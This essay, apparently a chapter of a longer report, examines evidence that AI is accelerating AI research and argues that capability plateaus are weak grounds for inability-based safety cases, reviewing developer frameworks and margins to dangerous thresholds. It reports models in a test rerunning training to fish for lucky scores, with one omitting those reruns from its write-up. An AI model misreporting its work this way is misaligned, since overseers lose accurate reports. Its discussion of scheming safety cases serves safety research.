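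Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

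The figure was 1.4 when other developers' models were included. METR said the difference could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. But Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that the company would also have needed more compute for experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses,

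software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling labor alone multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46, while doubling both labor and research compute doubles progress. Labor alone therefore brings 46% of the gain. Tadepalli concludes that counting the extra research compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. AI would not have produced the whole gain without that compute, even if the company bought it because AI had made its researchers more productive. This supports the skeptics' point about costs.

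The table applies the simple model of the loop to these estimates, using 50% as the upper limit of Tadepalli's share. The third column adds AI's share of the increase to the historical pace of 1. For example, 80% of an increase of 0.9 is 0.72, which gives 1.72.

| Overall pace | Share of the increase due to AI | Pace with AI's share alone | Loop strength (s) | Times stronger needed to sustain itself |
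|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.72 | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.32 | 0.24 | 4.1 |
| 1.4 | 50% | 1.20 | 0.17 | 6.0 |

METR's main estimates therefore imply a stronger loop than Naam's, but still one that doesn't sustain itself. The most cautious combination falls within Naam's range. These values assume that the loop's strength is constant, but the two sides disagree about how fast it is growing.

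There is little published evidence on whether bottlenecks or diminishing returns will stop AI R&D from accelerating further. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would do so. This directly contradicts Lambert and Naam, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR says the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't check whether there are no bottlenecks or whether METR looked for them in the wrong place.

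The assessment also suggests how outsiders could see a plateau that isn't there. Mowshowitz notes that anyone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at the model called Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Adding unreleased models raised an earlier estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. A flat stretch in public scores may therefore mean only that companies have held back their best models.

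### The AI Futures Project's shortened forecast

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. AI reaches that level roughly when a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

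They reached these dates in several ways:

- Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
- Extending the speedup that Anthropic's employees report gives mid-2028.
- Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027.
- Keeping only those runs of their own forecasting model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 gives a median of February 2027.

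The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them extend a recent acceleration at the same company. A short stretch of rising data also fits both continued growth and a curve that is about to flatten, so forecasters who extend the line are assuming which one will happen, as are those who fit a ceiling.

The February date deserves particular caution. Less than three months earlier, a 1.7-fold speedup by November had less than a 4% chance, even in the most aggressive version of the model. The new median therefore depends on a small, unusual subset of the model's simulations. The forecasters looked for what was wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusions.

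Lifland and Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts show how quickly such judgments change. In February, their *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They raised that figure to about 75% in July. In November, they and their colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. This doesn't contradict the earlier figures, which concern how far AI has advanced rather than how much it speeds up research. Still, someone who relied on the February figure alone would have expected the scenario's events to arrive late.

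### Can AI find the repairs?

To get past plateaus, AI systems have to find the changes that human developers found in the cases so far. Epoch AI tested something close to this in October 2026, giving two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong baseline (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers compared the results with those of SDPO, the self-distillation method, which neither model had seen.

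On a generous reading, Sol recovered 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method was slow. When training times were similar and Sol did not benefit from repeated runs, it recovered 15%, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

SDPO is an awkward measure of progress because Adhinarta and colleagues found that its gains on coding problems didn't carry over to new ones. Inventing a method is also different from repairing a stalled run. Minigo's developers learned their most important fix from Leela's forums, and Khatri and colleagues took theirs from MiniMax, so neither team needed an original idea. Other repairs came from comparing two programs' probabilities or counting how often training reused each position. That work is closer to the software tasks that agents already do well.

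The follow-up tests matter more here because the models didn't have to come up with the method themselves. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, still fell short of its results. So did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. A developer who rules out a repair after experiments like these may mistake a faulty trial for a real ceiling.

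Both models reran nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left its own out of its write-up. If an agent omitted such reruns after training had stalled, it would falsely report that the plateau had been broken. A person would have to repeat the comparison with several seeds to catch the error, and this checking is the kind of human bottleneck that Lambert describes.

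The test doesn't show what larger budgets would achieve. Three thousand GPU-hours is less than 1% of what Khatri and colleagues used, and the benefit of longer answers in their runs would have appeared only after about 35,000 GPU-hours. The test also covers only one method. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, though it accepts that agents make progress where success is easy to verify.

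These findings are compatible with METR's. A company can work twice as fast because AI writes and runs its experiments, even if people still choose the experiments and check the results. But the findings are evidence against forecasts that assume current agents are close to replacing those people.

### A forecast of a slowdown, and what followed

*METR Time Horizons*, published in early 2026, predicted that growth in AI models' time horizons would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, which later measurements can test. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes about half the time. The forecast put growth at about 10-fold a year, compared with about 3-fold before 2024.

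The forecast rests on a limit to spending and predicts slower growth rather than a ceiling. As long as reinforcement learning takes up a small part of a developer's compute budget, the developer can expand it much faster than the total budget. Raising its share from 1% to 50%, for example, is a 50-fold increase that nobody can repeat. After that, spending on reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the budget.

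By April there was no clear sign of the slowdown. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 to 4.5 months, because new models had kept to the faster trend. The new estimate implies growth of about 6 to 8 times a year, which is below the forecast's 10-fold rate but well above the old 3-fold rate. The two estimates may differ only in method.

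In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were still advancing quickly. METR's assessment of Anthropic had just found an acceleration, though on a different index. The forecast may still prove right, since it runs to the end of 2027.

It may also become impossible to check. Kinniment and colleagues warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure, and METR had already had to add longer tasks to its benchmark and remove flawed ones. If models outgrow the longest tasks, the measured time horizon could flatten while the models keep improving. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project explain that nobody knows what time horizon, if any, would mean that AI can replace a company's programmers. They now prefer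 to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, a measure that has no longest task but depends partly on programmers' self-reports.

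## Safety arguments that count a ceiling as a margin

Developers face a similar problem when they decide whether a model is safe to release. One way to argue that it is safe is to show that it isn't able to do serious harm. This is an inability argument, and in its simplest form it has three premises:

1. In tests, the model performed below the level that the developer considers dangerous.
2. The tests drew out the best performance the model is capable of.
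3. Nothing likely to happen before the next test will close the distance.

That distance is the safety margin. A plateau seems to support the third premise, since a model that has stopped improving should stay where it is. But if the plateau is an artifact, the model may start improving again when someone changes its data or software.

### The premises in detail

Inability arguments usually form part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (2024) breaks the argument into six steps:

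- A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, works out how the model or its users could cause unacceptable harm if nothing restricted them.
- The red team designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out those plans.
- The model fails the proxy tasks even after training on them, for example with human demonstrations.
- That training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
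- The model will go on failing as it learns, or as people modify it, while it is in use.
- The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies to compete with the users and the models.

This standard is demanding because the conclusion has to hold even if the developer publishes the model's weights and removes every restriction.

An artifact in training most directly threatens the fourth step. Like any training run, training a model on proxy tasks can level off because of rounding errors or because the tasks are too hard to learn from. The testers would see a flat curve below the dangerous level and conclude that they had found the model's limit. If someone repairs the fault after the tests, the fifth step fails too. An error in measurement threatens the third step, because a model that keeps running out of tokens may appear unable to do tasks that it can do.

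Repeated failure doesn't prove inability either. After gpt-oss-120b was given a worked solution to an easier problem, it solved most of the problems it had previously failed eight times. A safety test that treated eight failures as inability would have been wrong about the model.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes inability arguments as the core of developers' safety cases until then. Developers typically based these arguments on capability evaluations, which measure how well a model does on specific tasks. The paper mentions that a developer could in theory argue from an understanding of how the system works instead. The developer might then be able to explain why no change to the training would help, which they couldn't do from a list of failed tests.

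*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) works out an inability argument for cyberattacks. It cites a paper titled *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. If that claim is right, the fifth step is hard to defend even when nobody can afford to retrain the model.

### Inability arguments in 2026

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that inability arguments would dominate early safety cases but not later ones. Once models cross dangerous capability thresholds, developers have to argue that something will stop those capabilities from causing unacceptable harm.

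For some abilities, this has already happened. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended software and work out how to attack them without human direction. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

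Inability arguments still appear as parts of larger safety cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about the risk from misaligned models. The first is that Anthropic's models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and the others concern how the models are likely to behave and what would limit the harm. The report lists as a limitation that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

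*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a current example of an argument from a model's internal limits. It claims that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", partly because the system has been trained to refuse dangerous requests. This is weaker than the 2024 version because a model that refuses to help with a weapon may still know how to build one, and further training could remove the refusal. Refusals are little evidence of whether a plateau in ability is real.

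### How company frameworks treat the distance to a threshold

The largest developers publish frameworks that describe which abilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic's framework once set a margin of a sixfold buffer in scale between current models and a dangerous threshold, which gave the company time to prepare safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed at first to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

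Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure for its buffer in October 2024 because, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations wasn't "mature enough to make confident predictions" about how large the buffer should be. The company also disclosed that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish a sixfold buffer. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be minimal.

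A buffer in scale has another weakness that better evaluations wouldn't fix. A run that follows the saturating curve with a ceiling of 0.52 and illustrative values of R0 = 0.30 and B = 1.70 has a pass rate of 0.49 at three times Cmid. Six times as much compute raises that to just under 0.52, which would reassure a developer worried about a threshold of 0.60, and sixty times as much would look equally safe. But a repair that raises the ceiling can take the run past 0.60, and no amount of extra compute under the old recipe would have revealed this.

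#### What triggers a new test

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, has no numerical buffer. It took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version in December. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, whatever has happened in between. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. If it decides that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

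Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, comes closest to an explicit margin. Google defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and sets alert thresholds to warn it if a model might reach such a level before the next full assessment. Google calls the room this leaves a "safety buffer" but doesn't give its size. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or adjust the thresholds. This follows Google DeepMind's (2024) plan to test often enough to have notice before a model reached a dangerous level.

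Google also makes some allowance for later improvement. Its tests aim to use extra computing time and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. This covers improvements that people can make around a finished model, but not a fault in the training, unless the testers retrain the model and happen to fix the fault.

Google fully assesses a new model before its first external release. It fully assesses a later version if that version has meaningful new abilities or materially better performance, and if Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. To decide, Google considers factors such as the model's size and its scores on general benchmarks, and it may run shorter versions of its tests for dangerous skills. These shorter tests matter a great deal because a repair that mostly improved one dangerous skill might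 not show up on the general benchmarks.

If a model reaches none of Google's levels, the company accepts the risk because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to severe harm. This is an inability argument, although Google doesn't use the term. It relies on the model's measured level and on repeated testing, not on a flat training curve.

When Google assesses a model's ability to do AI research, it may also consider how much the model speeds up the company's own work. It reasons that other groups are unlikely to put significantly more effort into this than Google does. But effort is an imperfect guide to who will find a fix. MiniMax fixed its stalled run mainly by changing the precision of one layer, and any team could copy that change once MiniMax published it.

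#### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to the level a model has reached, whether or not the model is still improving. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At a "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach. By August the company was rewriting it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

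OpenAI has also acted before a model reached a threshold. It says that in June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, it described plans for stronger safeguards and wider testing. It first announced that Astra might reach the Critical threshold, and later that it had. OpenAI attributes the change to more evidence and additional tests. The distance to a threshold can therefore disappear because testers learn more about a model, without any breakthrough in training. OpenAI avoided the worst form of this error because it had never declared Astra safely below the threshold.

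#### A threshold that depends on the pace of progress

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for automated AI research that depends partly on how fast AI is improving, though the policy doesn't count a flat training curve as evidence of safety. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that constant or slowing progress would not meet this second condition, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It reasoned that such a trend may simply continue, with AI's help offsetting whatever else is slowing progress.

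That is reasonable if the company can measure the pace. But Anthropic's clearest evaluations have saturated and no longer show gains, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an account of the August risk report. Saturated tests would make progress look slower than it is, and could hide the doubling that the threshold is supposed to detect.

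The margin is also narrow. METR's later estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace had a wide confidence interval that included 2. METR's measure isn't identical to Anthropic's, but an estimate that uncertain can't show that a company is safely below 2. In February, Anthropic had already acknowledged that its AI research threshold was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

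A developer can also change the margin by moving the threshold. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, but now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may give significant help but don't meet the new threshold. The change may be justified, and Anthropic says the new definition tracks the threat more closely. Still, anyone comparing margins from different years has to check whether the model or the threshold changed.

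### A margin of eight points

Suppose that a developer measures a ceiling of 0.52 and considers 0.60 dangerous. The margin is

0.60 − 0.52 = 0.08

In Khatri and colleagues' early recipe, a single change in numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. An increase of the same size here would eliminate the margin and put the model's ceiling one point above the threshold.

The threshold is invented, and a pass rate in mathematics doesn't measure danger. A model could get much better at competition problems without becoming more useful to an attacker. Any increase in danger also needn't be proportional to the increase in pass rate. Suppose a harmful project has ten steps, and the model's chance of completing each one equals its pass rate. Its chance of completing all ten is 0.52^10, or 0.14%, before the repair and 0.61^10, or 0.71%, after it. The nine-point rise in pass rate makes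 success about five times as likely. For someone who can try 100 times and recognize a success, the chance rises from 13% to 51%.

More generally, if someone removes the artifact,

chance of crossing = chance that the plateau is an artifact × chance that removing it gains more than the margin

The results vary enormously with the inputs:

| Chance that the plateau is an artifact | Chance that removing it gains more than the margin | Chance of crossing |
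|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 30% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 40% | 24% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The first input is unknown because nobody has an unbiased count of how many plateaus are artifacts. The second is unknown because the published gains from repairs come mostly from mathematics, coding and games, and from attempts that worked, so they don't establish how much a repair typically raises scores on tests of dangerous abilities.

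The formula also omits some factors. If it isn't certain that someone will find the fault before the next test, the result should be multiplied by the probability that someone will. But a model can cross a threshold without any artifact, because its developer gives it better tools or trains it longer under a recipe that hasn't leveled off. A single plateau may also have more than one cause. Two repairs that each add five points would together exceed an eight-point margin, though neither would alone.

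The size of the margin is the one part of this calculation that the developer can choose.

### The case for using ceilings as evidence

A measured ceiling still has some value, because a model that fails a well-designed test after serious attempts to train it is less likely to be dangerous than one that passes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* described reasonable inability arguments as possible in 2024. Anthropic's policy recommends allowing a developer's first case against sabotage by AI to "rely heavily on capability limitations" when the risk is only just plausible.

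Most repairs also produce small gains. New problems for ProRL-1.5B-v2, worked solutions for Qwen3-8B and longer answers in ScaleRL each added about three to five points. An eight-point margin would have covered those gains, but not the gain from the precision fix or the roughly nine points that gpt-oss-120b gained from new problems and Gemma 3 4B from an answer key. The comparison is rough because the gains come from different tests, but it suggests that large jumps are uncommon, though not extremely rare.

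A developer can respond by testing more often and widening the margin to cover the growth expected between tests plus the largest sudden gain that seems plausible. If scores normally rise by one point a month, tests take place every three months and a repair might add nine points, the margin needs to be at least 12 points. That would have been slightly too small for Khatri and colleagues' model, whose fitted ceiling rose by 12.5 points, from 0.52 to 0.645, between the early recipe and the best version of ScaleRL.

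The opposite policy, assuming that models will surpass every limit, ignores evidence. It would treat a small model that can barely add like the most capable model in the world, and it would give developers no reason to test either one. It would also use a lot of compute. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%, which is hard to justify for a model with no realistic way to cause a catastrophe.

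This defense is convincing for models so far below every threshold that even an unusually large repair would not bring them to one. It is much weaker for the leading models, because their developers now report that these models have reached some thresholds and that they can't easily rule out others. Near a threshold, the margin is too small, so the developer has to show that its safeguards would work even if the ceiling turned out to be false.

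### Who can lift a plateau after release

The defense also assumes that the developer will be able to test the model again after any retraining. A company that keeps a model's weights private largely controls whether anyone retrains the model. It can test each new version and withdraw any that turns out to be dangerous.

Once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can look for the fault. Zeng and colleagues have already done this with harmless skills, getting NVIDIA's ProRL-1.5B-v2 to improve again with a small fraction of the original training.

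Many people working separately can also find what one team missed. Suppose that each of 100 groups has only a 1% chance of finding a particular repair. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

The group that finds the repair need not mean any harm. But if it publishes the repair, as researchers normally do, people with worse intentions can use it. The developer also learns from the publication that the ceiling was an artifact and can correct the next model, but it can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

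For public weights, the fifth step of the inability argument therefore has to hold for as long as people keep copies. The model must stay below the dangerous level under every recipe anyone tries in that time, so a buffer designed to last until the next assessment isn't enough. Google's criteria for accepting a model that is below all the company's levels don't require a wider buffer when the weights will be public.

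Theft creates the same problem for companies that never publish their weights. Anthropic recommends protecting against people who steal or modify a model's weights, but its recommendations apply to models that have already reached a dangerous threshold. If a company protects a model less because of a false ceiling, thieves could steal the model and then fix the flaw that was holding it back.
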